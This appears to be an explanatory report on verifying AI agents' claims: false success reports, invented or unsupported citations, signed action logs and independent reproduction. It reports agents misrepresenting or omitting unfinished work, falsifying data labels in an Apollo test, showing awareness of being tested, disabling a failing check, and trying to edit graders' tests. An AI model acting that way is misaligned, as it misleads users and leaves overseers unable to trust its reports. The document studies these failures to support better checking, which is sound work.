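| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
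| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often failed to mention that its review was incomplete, while Opus 5 did the reverse. Grok-4.6 therefore ranks as the most honest model in the table if only false statements are counted, but behind Opus 5 if omissions are counted too.

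Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the designers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had at least warned their readers.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control a robot. An agent had to judge from camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback whether it had completed the task. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, failed 20 of 75 attempts. It correctly reported 14 of those failures and claimed success in three (15%). Two systems using Anthropic's Opus models failed 38 and 41 times and claimed success in 13 (34%) and 11 (27%) of those attempts. Some of the failed attempts ended before the agent made any claim, often because it had used up its budget. Excluding those, the rate of false success claims is 18%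 for Astra and 48% for both Opus systems.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims about actions the model took or checks it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a second test, the search tool was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. On slightly revised versions of the two tests, GPT-6 Sol's rates were lower than its predecessor's by factors of nearly 8 and nearly 16. These ratios are good evidence of progress between models, but they don't show how often a user should expect a false report. OpenAI warns that rates on such tasks will not match those in ordinary use.

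OpenAI came closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model flagged low-severity faults in 13.6% of tasks with Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Overclaimed success is only one of these faults, so neither figure is a rate of false reports.

The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in models. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model. It had only a few days for testing, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

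### Why agents report success they have not had

Many false reports begin with an inference. The agent does something that ought to produce a result, then reports the result. Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 56 of them, the agent had treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something further. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real service, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, and on the user's next attempt it hung. Another agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine it relied on was discarding every command. (The sample contains only errors that a user caught and the agent conceded, so errors that users rarely notice are probably underrepresented.)

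Agents also misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check in 45 of the 339 claims. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line and reported "All clean". The summary line can appear even when the checker has found errors, and a later run did find one. Among the failures that users described to Mittal and colleagues, 10.3% involved a false account of the agent's actions, 3.2% a false account of its surroundings and 3.1% a false account of its tools. These percentages are shares of users' complaints, so they don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong. Ash's report that it had deleted the secret may be another error of this kind, if Ash mistook its own email setup for the mailbox itself.

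Neither explanation fits OverclaimBench very well. The agents' own records showed which files they had opened, so they did not need to infer anything. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which losing track of a few files would not explain.

Agents may report success out of habit, as a way to end a task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. It could not determine whether they had misjudged the situation or reported success by default. Not every model has this habit. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

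Training could teach models to overclaim. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of it, both earn the same score, and honestly admitting that the work is unfinished may earn a lower one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* describes two ways models could learn to overclaim. The model might learn to satisfy the grader, which researchers call specification gaming. Or the training tasks might have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and it would show only later, on tedious tasks where doing the work takes more effort than claiming to have done it.

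The study did not test either idea, and the other evidence is suggestive at best. The study notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite a model that simulated tool responses and learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Perhaps honesty learned on impossible tasks does not extend to tedious ones. A more decisive experiment would train two otherwise identical agents, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also reads the log.

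### Confidence and self-checks

Readers can't rely on an agent's tone to tell true reports from false ones, because an agent can sound confident when it is unsure. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

When language models judged whether agents in Advani's customer-service data had completed their tasks, phrases that asserted success raised the ratings by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. No judge had more than a 0.65 chance of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. A simple program trained on the vocabulary of labelled closing messages reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The wording therefore does help to tell false successes from real ones, but the program needed many checked conversations of the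 same kind to learn the difference.

Asking an agent for a percentage would at least make its confidence testable. An agent is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the reports it marks as 90% certain turn out to be true. Nobody can judge this from a single report, so the percentage is of little use until someone has checked many of the agent's reports.

Asking an agent to check itself sometimes works. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for every email received in a 12-hour window, and it listed six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned all 18 conversations. In Yang and colleagues' cases, agents also found their mistakes after a specific objection, but the study selected cases in which the agent conceded, so it cannot show how often an objection works. In Apollo's test, by contrast, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld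 a correction when asked some follow-up questions.

Asking a model to look for errors in general probably catches fewer than asking it to look for specific kinds. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs from other agents' work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of them, and 87% when its instructions were based on the kinds of error the researchers had identified. An agent that checks its own work is less independent and may do worse.

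More reasoning does not guarantee an accurate report either. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model built to reason at length before it answers, claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest share of any model. In its reasoning, the model explained why the task was complete but did not verify that it was. Asking an agent to check its own work can still be worthwhile, since it takes little effort and may turn up an error, but the claim remains unverified if the check finds nothing.

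### Why a rate does not carry over

In the browser experiment, a model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. gpt-oss-120b had slightly more false successes than Mistral Small on the counting task (20 against 18) but far fewer on the deletion task (2 against 12). If the tasks differed only in difficulty, the same model should have done better on both. This is a single reversal in a small table, but larger studies also found big differences between tasks.

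In Advani's data, agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecom tasks. One difference is that the simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently, so a false claim that the problem was fixed would have been exposed during the conversation. If this explains the lower rate, independent checks may prevent false reports as well as catch them. But the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests of this kind before concluding that the checking was the cause.

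Researchers also choose tasks for different purposes. OverclaimBench uses large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and it warns against applying its rates to all agentic work. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so its row in the table covers only the two text tasks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains the appeal of impossible tasks, on which any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. Such tasks make false reports easy to identify but are little help in estimating how often those reports occur when success is possible.

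A company that wants a rate for its own use would have to check a sample of reports about the same kind of task, from the same version of the agent. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect. Suppose the manager from the storage example had checked the agent's last twenty reports and all were true. If a fraction $p$ of the agent's reports is false and each report is independent of the others, the chance that all twenty are true is $(1-p)^{20}$. That chance is still 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so twenty true reports are compatible with an agent that misreports about one task in seven.

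## Checking the references behind a claim

Twenty true reports reveal little about the twenty-first. A reference can be more useful, because it gives the reader something to inspect. One claim in the storage example was that the old compression library no longer gets security updates, and the agent gave no source. Suppose the company asks for one and the agent adds a link. To find out what the link is worth, someone can ask four questions:

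1. Does the reference exist? The link may lead nowhere.
2. Does it support the claim? It may lead to the library's home page, which has nothing on it about updates.
3. Is it enough for a claim this strong? A forum post by a user who hasn't seen an update for a year is relevant, but it doesn't establish that updates have ended.
4. Did someone other than the agent produce it? The link may open a summary that the agent wrote an hour earlier.

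If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, there is usually no point in asking the rest. The first is by far the easiest to answer, since a program can test a link in a second, whereas judging whether evidence is sufficient takes someone who knows the subject. The same questions apply, with some changes, to logs and other records of what an agent did.

### NIST's citation probes

The tools that NIST is building to compare agents' claims with documents automate the second and third questions. NIST calls them probes. Its test system takes a research question and a collection of trusted documents, rates every passage for relevance, writes a report with citations, and then runs the probes on each citation. A probe is a language model with a strict rubric. It returns a verdict and a written reason, which the system stores beside the report. The demonstration version has three probes:

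- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim at all?
- Completeness: does the text convey the source's full message, or only a convenient part of it?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough evidence for what the claim requires?

Suppose the library's maintainers announce that free security updates end in March, but paying customers will get them for two more years. An agent that cites the announcement for "security updates end in March" might pass on faithfulness but should fail on completeness because it left out the paying customers. The forum post would fail on sufficiency.

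None of the three covers a source's existence or its independence from the agent. NIST's design largely ensures both, since people choose the documents beforehand and the agent can't add a page it invented or wrote. This safeguard is missing when an agent searches the open web. NIST presented the probes as early research in April 2026, and its description includes no figures for how often their verdicts are right.

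### References that do not exist

Research agents, which AI companies often sell as "deep research", search the web over many steps and write long reports with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from two of these agents and from eight models with simpler web search. When a page didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. If there was a copy, the page had existed and later disappeared. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links, and 5% to 18% failed to load for either reason. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, but the figures for invented links could also be too high, because they would include real pages that the archive never copied.

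The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the simpler systems. However, most of those links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. It may have cited only pages it had visited, but Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect its workings to check.

Dead links are at least easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that the program confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three, from 16% in the case of GPT-5.1. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The program couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of links worked, often because a website blocked automated visitors. The researchers tried a sample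 of these links in an ordinary browser and found that most of the pages existed.

Human authors and reviewers also miss invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched papers from three language-processing conferences and found at least one reference to a non-existent work in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers had one. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references that a detection company had found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three verified invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.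 The three studies used different methods, so their rates are not comparable, but both studies that compared years found a sharp rise.

Automatic searches for invented references raise many false alarms. The program that Sakai and colleagues used flagged 2,950 papers for having at least one reference that it couldn't find in any database. A manual check found an invented reference in only 295 of them. The program had often misread the reference list. Invented references appeared in about 5% of the papers with one flagged reference and 61% of those with four. A failed search is therefore a reason to look more closely, and several failures in one document are a much stronger reason.

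A reference can be wrong even if its link opens a real paper. About a third of the references Ansari classified paired an invented description with a real identifier or link for a different paper. Someone who clicks and sees a real paper may well stop there, so the check has to include whether the title and authors match the reference.

The total number of invented references is uncertain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which authors post before peer review. Some real works never match a database because of misprints or gaps, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen since language models came into wide use. In outline, for $N$ references,

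$$\text{invented references} \approx N \times (u_{\text{now}} - u_{\text{before}}),$$

where $u$ is the unmatched share. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, an archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. Projected to the end of the year, the estimate for four archives was 146,932 invented references in 2025. A study in *The Lancet* found far fewer, 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to the review *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). For PubMed Central, a largely biomedical archive, Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,000 in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study may have searched fewer papers or demanded stronger proof, and the excess may include some real works that the databases missed.

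### References that do not support the claim

It is much more common for a reference to exist and fail to support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and checked each citation in three ways. A program tested the link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are five of the results:

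| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checked only that each link opened a page on the right subject would have accepted nearly all of these citations. Newer models also do not necessarily cite better, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

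The last column is probably too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the method applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain, and the researchers calibrated the judge on only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The differences between models are easier to trust than the percentages. A failed claim isn't necessarily false, because the citation may just point to the wrong page.

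When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. They tested only two models this way, but the result gives reason to doubt that a long list of sources is a sign of care.

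Facts can also lose their sources as they pass from one agent to another. Many research systems consist of several agents: some search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, in three open-source systems. They distinguished four errors:

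- the agent's input doesn't support the sentence;
- the sentence relies on input that had no citation;
- the input had a citation, but the agent dropped it;
- the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs and lost others.

Agents made few mistakes when they summarised a single document, but when Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the documents from one search, 62% of the sampled sentences had mistakes. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its input supported, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. So when a reader finds that a source doesn't support a sentence, the agent may have made the sentence up, or it may have found the information in another source and lost track of which one. These figures come from an automated judge that matched human labels on 76% of 50 test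 sentences.

Two simple changes raised the share of supported claims by 5%. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it raw excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Asking the agent whether it has checked its references is less promising. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a system whose report listed 24 references and described them all as verified. Several links were dead, and others led to reviews when the task required original research.

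### Conclusions that go beyond their sources

Kosmos is a research agent that Edison Scientific built to analyse scientific data. It works for up to 12 hours on a dataset, reads about 1,500 papers, and cites a paper or a piece of its own analysis code for every statement in its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test them. The experts reran analyses of their own or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate:

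| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Statement about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation of the two together | 57.9% |

The low figure for synthesis makes sense, because an agent can cite a good source for each of two facts and still have none for the conclusion it draws from them. In one run, Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. The measurements existed and Kosmos reported them correctly, but they showed the amounts present at one moment, and ruling out new production requires measuring rates over time. The conclusion would pass the first two questions but fail the third.

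Hiding the citations from the experts was a good way to keep them from following the agent's reasoning, but it meant that the audit measured only whether the statements were right. A statement could be rated accurate even if its reference didn't support it.

The developer ran the audit and chose the three reports as representative. Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the statements were syntheses, and 11 of those were accurate. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Concluding that interpretations are less reliable than the results they are based on would be safer than quoting 57.9% as Kosmos's accuracy rate for syntheses.

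### Sources that depend on the agent or on each other

The fourth question is whether the source would contain the same information if the agent had never started the task. The maintainers' announcement would, but the agent's research notes and any page another agent wrote from them would not.

Sources can also depend on each other. One of the invented references at NeurIPS had already appeared, word for word, in the first version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from that paper and repeated it. Two papers with the same reference can look like confirmation when one error is behind both. The large count of invented references has the same weakness, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a work as real if several papers cited the same title. An invented title that enough people had copied would have passed. (Someone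 may also plant a page for agents to find, which calls for other defences.)

Records of an agent's actions can't be independent in this sense, since the actions produce them. Their value as evidence depends on who writes them and who can change them afterwards.

### Four kinds of evidence for an action

Suppose an agent has to compress twelve monthly files of customer records and then delete the originals. The disk fills up while it is working on September's file, which comes out empty. The agent carries on and reports, "All twelve files compressed, originals deleted." Four kinds of evidence could support or undermine that report:

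| Evidence | What it establishes here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A summary by the agent | The agent reported success | Whether any of it happened |
| A log kept by the surrounding software | The agent ran twelve compressions, of which eleven returned "success" and one "disk full", and then twelve deletions | Whether anyone has edited the log, whether the tools' messages were right, and what has changed since |
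| A signed or hash-chained log | The same, and nobody has altered the entries unnoticed since signing | Whether the entries were accurate when someone signed them |
| An end-state check | Eleven files unpack, and September's is empty | How the files got into this state, and what else the agent did on the way |

The order is from weakest to strongest evidence on whether the company's records are safe, which is probably what matters most to the company. The log is much better evidence than the summary because the agent doesn't write it, so it includes the error the agent left out. This advantage disappears if the agent can edit the log, and shrinks if the agent attaches only selected extracts. The tools' messages can also be wrong. If the routine had garbled March's file and then returned "success", the log would show a success.

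An end-state check could detect the damage to March's file, but only by comparing the unpacked file with the original, which the agent has deleted. The company therefore has to plan the check before the work begins, by keeping a copy of each file or recording its hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents almost certainly changes the code.

The log is better evidence than the end state for claims about what the agent did. A colleague might notice the empty September file and repair it from a backup before anyone runs the check. All twelve files would then be compressed, but the agent's claim to have compressed them all would still be false.

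### A draft format for signed records

Hashes can also protect the log. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

$$r_i = (i,\ a_i,\ h_{i-1}), \qquad h_i = H(r_i),$$

where $a_i$ describes the $i$-th action and $H$ computes the hash. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, also signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone later changes September's "disk full" to "success", the record no longer fits its signature and its hash no longer matches the one in the next record.

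*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a format of this kind for agents' actions. It is an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, submitted by one person to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft, which expires on 29 January 2027. According to its own notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

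Anyone who has the records and the operator's public key can check them without access to the operator's systems. The checking program finds the key, confirms that it is the one the records specify, recomputes every hash, checks that the records link up in order, and verifies the signatures. It returns "valid" if every check passed and "invalid" if it found a key but a record failed against it, for example because of a bad signature. It returns "unverifiable" if it couldn't complete the checks, perhaps because it couldn't reach the key. Only "valid" counts as success. A missing record also produces "unverifiable", because it leaves a gap in the numbering, so readers shouldn't dismiss that verdict as a technical fault.

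Msebenzi acknowledges several limits. A valid chain doesn't prove that the records were accurate when the operator signed them, that the result was correct, or which model acted. The operator signs records of its own agent's work, so the signer is not independent. The times in the records are also the operator's own claims. An operator that controls every copy could keep two valid but contradictory chains. Recording the latest hash in a public register would let outsiders detect this, but the draft doesn't require it. Under the draft, each record would also be linked to the agent's permission for the action, but the existing software doesn't do this yet.

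In the storage example, a signed log would protect the company against a later cover-up, but it wouldn't help if the logging software had wrongly recorded "success" in the first place.

Signatures also don't establish whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Action Evidence Graphs and Evidence Policy Replay for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-AEG)*, another individual draft from the same month, Schrock (2026) notes that agents' actions now generate many kinds of signed record, but says no specification defines when a collection of them is enough for someone to rely on.

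### Success by the wrong route

Sometimes the end state passes the test but the claim is still wrong. CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed the successful ones that CAISI reported in late 2025.

In some runs, the agent had looked up a published solution to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. In others, it had satisfied the automatic test without doing the task. One model was supposed to fix a fault that made a check in some software fail, but it disabled the check instead. It could then have truthfully reported that the tests passed, but not that it had fixed the fault. Someone with only the test results couldn't have known that the fault remained, whereas the log showed exactly what the agent had changed.

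The storage routine could go wrong in the same way. An agent that deletes two years of old records before it measures the archive can truthfully report that the archive is 30% smaller. Checking the archive's size would confirm the figure, but the log would show that the saving didn't come from compression.

Successful cases were fairly rare on most of the tests CAISI examined, but attempts were much more common. Some agents tried to edit the tests themselves, which never worked because the scoring system restored the originals before grading. Any end-state check should be similarly protected from changes by the agent. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, so a clean result doesn't prove that an agent took a legitimate route.

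### When a reference raises a claim's level

An unopened link is enough to make a claim referenced, but given the rates above it deserves little extra trust. Even for the best model tested by Onweller and colleagues, roughly one claim in four lacked support on the cited page. It makes sense to treat the level as provisional until someone opens the reference, and to withdraw it if the reference turns out to be dead or beside the point. For the claim about the library, that would work as follows:

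| What the agent cites | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| A link that doesn't load | None; the claim is still unverified |
| The library's home page | None, once someone has looked |
| Its own notes, which repeat the claim | None; this is the agent's word again |
| A user's forum post | Supports only a weaker claim, that one user has seen no updates for a year |
| The maintainers' announcement that all updates have ended | Raises the claim to referenced |

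A file that the agent made can still count if it contains more than the claim itself, such as a table of file sizes rather than a note that repeats "30% smaller". Adding more references doesn't raise the level further. Of the systems that Rao and colleagues tested on the same questions, Google's research agent produced the most links per question and had the highest share of invented links.

A claim about an action counts as referenced if it has a complete log that the agent can't edit. A signature makes the log harder to tamper with but doesn't change the claim's level. If someone else runs an end-state check, a claim about the result can move up to the next level.

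Whoever records the level should also note which of the four questions have been answered. The entry for the library might be: "Referenced. The link works, and the maintainers' announcement gives an end date. Nobody has checked whether our support contract extends it."

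## Reproducing a result independently

A reader who opens an agent's table of file sizes is still relying on the agent's measurements. To check them independently, someone else has to measure the files again in a way that could produce a different answer.

### From the claim to the comparison

Suppose a colleague wants to check that the compression routine made the customer archive 30% smaller without losing data. She could go about it like this:

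1. She writes down which archive and which version of the routine the claim is about, and decides that a saving between 29% and 31% will count as a match. For the contents she allows no tolerance.
2. She gets the archive from a backup and the routine from the company's code store, not from the agent's working folder.
3. She runs the routine on a newly installed machine that has none of the agent's files on it.
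4. She measures the saving and checks the unpacked files against the originals.
5. If the results differ from the claim, she looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

Earlier, the colleague got the same saving as the agent. Suppose instead that the routine stops on the new machine because it needs a 6-gigabyte table of repeated text that the agent had built beforehand and never mentioned. She copies the table over, and the routine shrinks the archive from 100 gigabytes to 70. But nobody can unpack the files without the table, so the company has to store that too, for a total of 76 gigabytes, and the saving is 24% rather than 30%. If she had run the routine on the agent's machine, where the table was already in place, she might never have noticed that the routine needed it.

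It also matters that she chose her tolerance before she saw the result. If she had seen the 24% first, she might have decided that it was close enough to 30%.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new data

She reran the agent's code on the agent's data, which is the easiest kind of reproduction. Someone could also rebuild the routine from the agent's written description, or test the claim on different data. (ACM's separate badges for reproduced and replicated results depend on whether the second team used the authors' artifact.) Each method can catch errors that the others miss:

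| Method | In the storage example | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | A colleague runs the agent's routine on a fresh copy of the archive | Invented or miscopied figures, missing files, dependence on one machine | Bugs in the code, faults in the data |
| Rebuild the method from its description | A programmer writes a new routine from the agent's notes | Bugs in the original code, steps missing from the description | Faults in the data, a mistaken idea behind the method |
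| Test the claim on new data | A colleague runs the routine on another department's archive | Results that hold only for one data set | Errors in the method that affect every data set |

If the agent's measuring script has a bug, every rerun of that script will give the same 30%. A failed test on new data may only limit where the result applies. If another department's archive shrinks by only 10%, the saving on the customer archive may still be 30%, but the company shouldn't expect that saving elsewhere.

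One replication of published research combined several of these methods. In 1999, Pielke and a co-author reported that hurricanes did much more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years, the opposite phases of a Pacific climate cycle. In 2026, Pielke repeated the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then applied the method to the 28 hurricane seasons since the original study. The relationship held in both periods. He used newer temperature and damage data and a slightly different threshold, so the count of El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 fell from 22 to 20. Because he was checking his own paper, the reproduction was not independent, but data from the later seasons could have contradicted his finding.

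### PaperBench and the fresh machine

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) makes the clean environment part of a test for AI agents. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code that produces the paper's results, along with one script that runs everything from the beginning. The agent may search the web but may not look at the authors' code.

When the agent finishes, the testers copy its files to a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the agent has never used. They run the script there and keep a log. A language model then compares the new output with the paper. A result that appeared only during the agent's own session doesn't count, and neither does one that the agent typed into a results file. But running the script on a fresh machine wouldn't reveal whether it just prints the paper's numbers, so someone still has to read the code.

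A company could adopt most of this for ordinary work by asking its agents for a script that runs from scratch, then running it on a machine the agents can't access.

Deciding whether the output matched took much more preparation. Starace and colleagues divided 20 papers into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, with help from an author of each paper. The authors also clarified points their papers had left vague, help that most people reproducing a paper don't have. In April 2025 the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and the best agent tested on those three reached 26.6%. Much stronger models have since replaced those agents, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

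### What agents can reproduce in 2026

Today's best agents can nearly always rerun code that works. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a paper, without instructions for running them, and asks for particular results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and the next four each solved 38. The correction was necessary because 20 of the original 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file.

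Papers as their authors actually leave them are harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed one result, a tolerance and a computing budget for each before any agent started. Success depended heavily on what the authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Agent's task | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
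| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Several differences could explain why the best agent managed only 41% in the easiest group when agents on CORE-Bench got close to 100%. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code somebody has already run successfully, whereas Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the materials were available but didn't reproduce the results themselves. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. The software around a model matters too. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of CORE-Bench tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51% in another framework. So the 41% probably understates what the strongest agents could do, though it isn't clear by how much.

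The most common mistake was to implement the method from the paper without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used 29% of their budgets on average, so lack of computing time was not the main problem.

Results from other fields are more encouraging. According to K-Dense, a vendor of AI tools for science, Claude Code reproduced 78% of the social science papers and 93% of the individual analyses in a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues.

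An agent's statement that it has reproduced a result is itself an unverified claim. The agents in the RECLAIM test claimed 128 successes, and the auditor, a language model that read their logs and output files, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and got 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash erred the other way, with 19 claims and 27 confirmed successes. (The auditor agreed fairly well with human graders, but it could only recompute figures from saved output and never ran an experiment again.)

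Different teams can also disagree. In a 19-day challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, participants used coding agents to examine papers accepted at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers and that independent teams got conflicting results on 242. The other papers may still be correct, since materials were sometimes missing and some tests ran only at a small scale. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes an older effort in which one researcher, working more patiently, reproduced a larger share. Of 255 attempts, 162 succeeded, all without the authors' code.

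### One distance, twelve estimates

An astronomy study shows that both successful and failed reproductions can be hard to interpret. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents retrace a 2022 paper about a population of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper reported a spread around the centre of about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years.

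The agents' early attempts all found the paper's main result, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre, but they didn't get 2.7. The description left three choices open:

- Which stars belong in the sample? The selection rule in the paper gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the authors had used 18,000 to 20,000. The researchers defined three plausible samples.
- Should the analysis leave out the region close to the plane of the galaxy, or use the whole sky?
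- Should it correct a known offset in the measured parallaxes?

Parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers use it to work out distance:

$$\text{distance in kiloparsecs} = \frac{1}{\text{parallax in milliarcseconds}}.$$

The offset is only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but the parallaxes of distant stars are small enough for it to matter. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds would be 8.0 kiloparsecs away. Correcting the parallax to 0.145 milliarcseconds reduces the distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

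The researchers fixed 12 variants of the analysis before running any, one for each combination of three samples, two regions and two treatments of the offset. They didn't use the published value to choose among them. Every variant ran without trouble. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one variant, which used the whole sky and corrected the offset, gave about 2.70.

The agents had read the 2022 paper, which mentioned the correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds, but they did not realise that it mattered for this calculation until they saw its effect in the twelve results. If an agent had run the matching variant first, it would have reported a successful reproduction without understanding why the calculation needed the correction.

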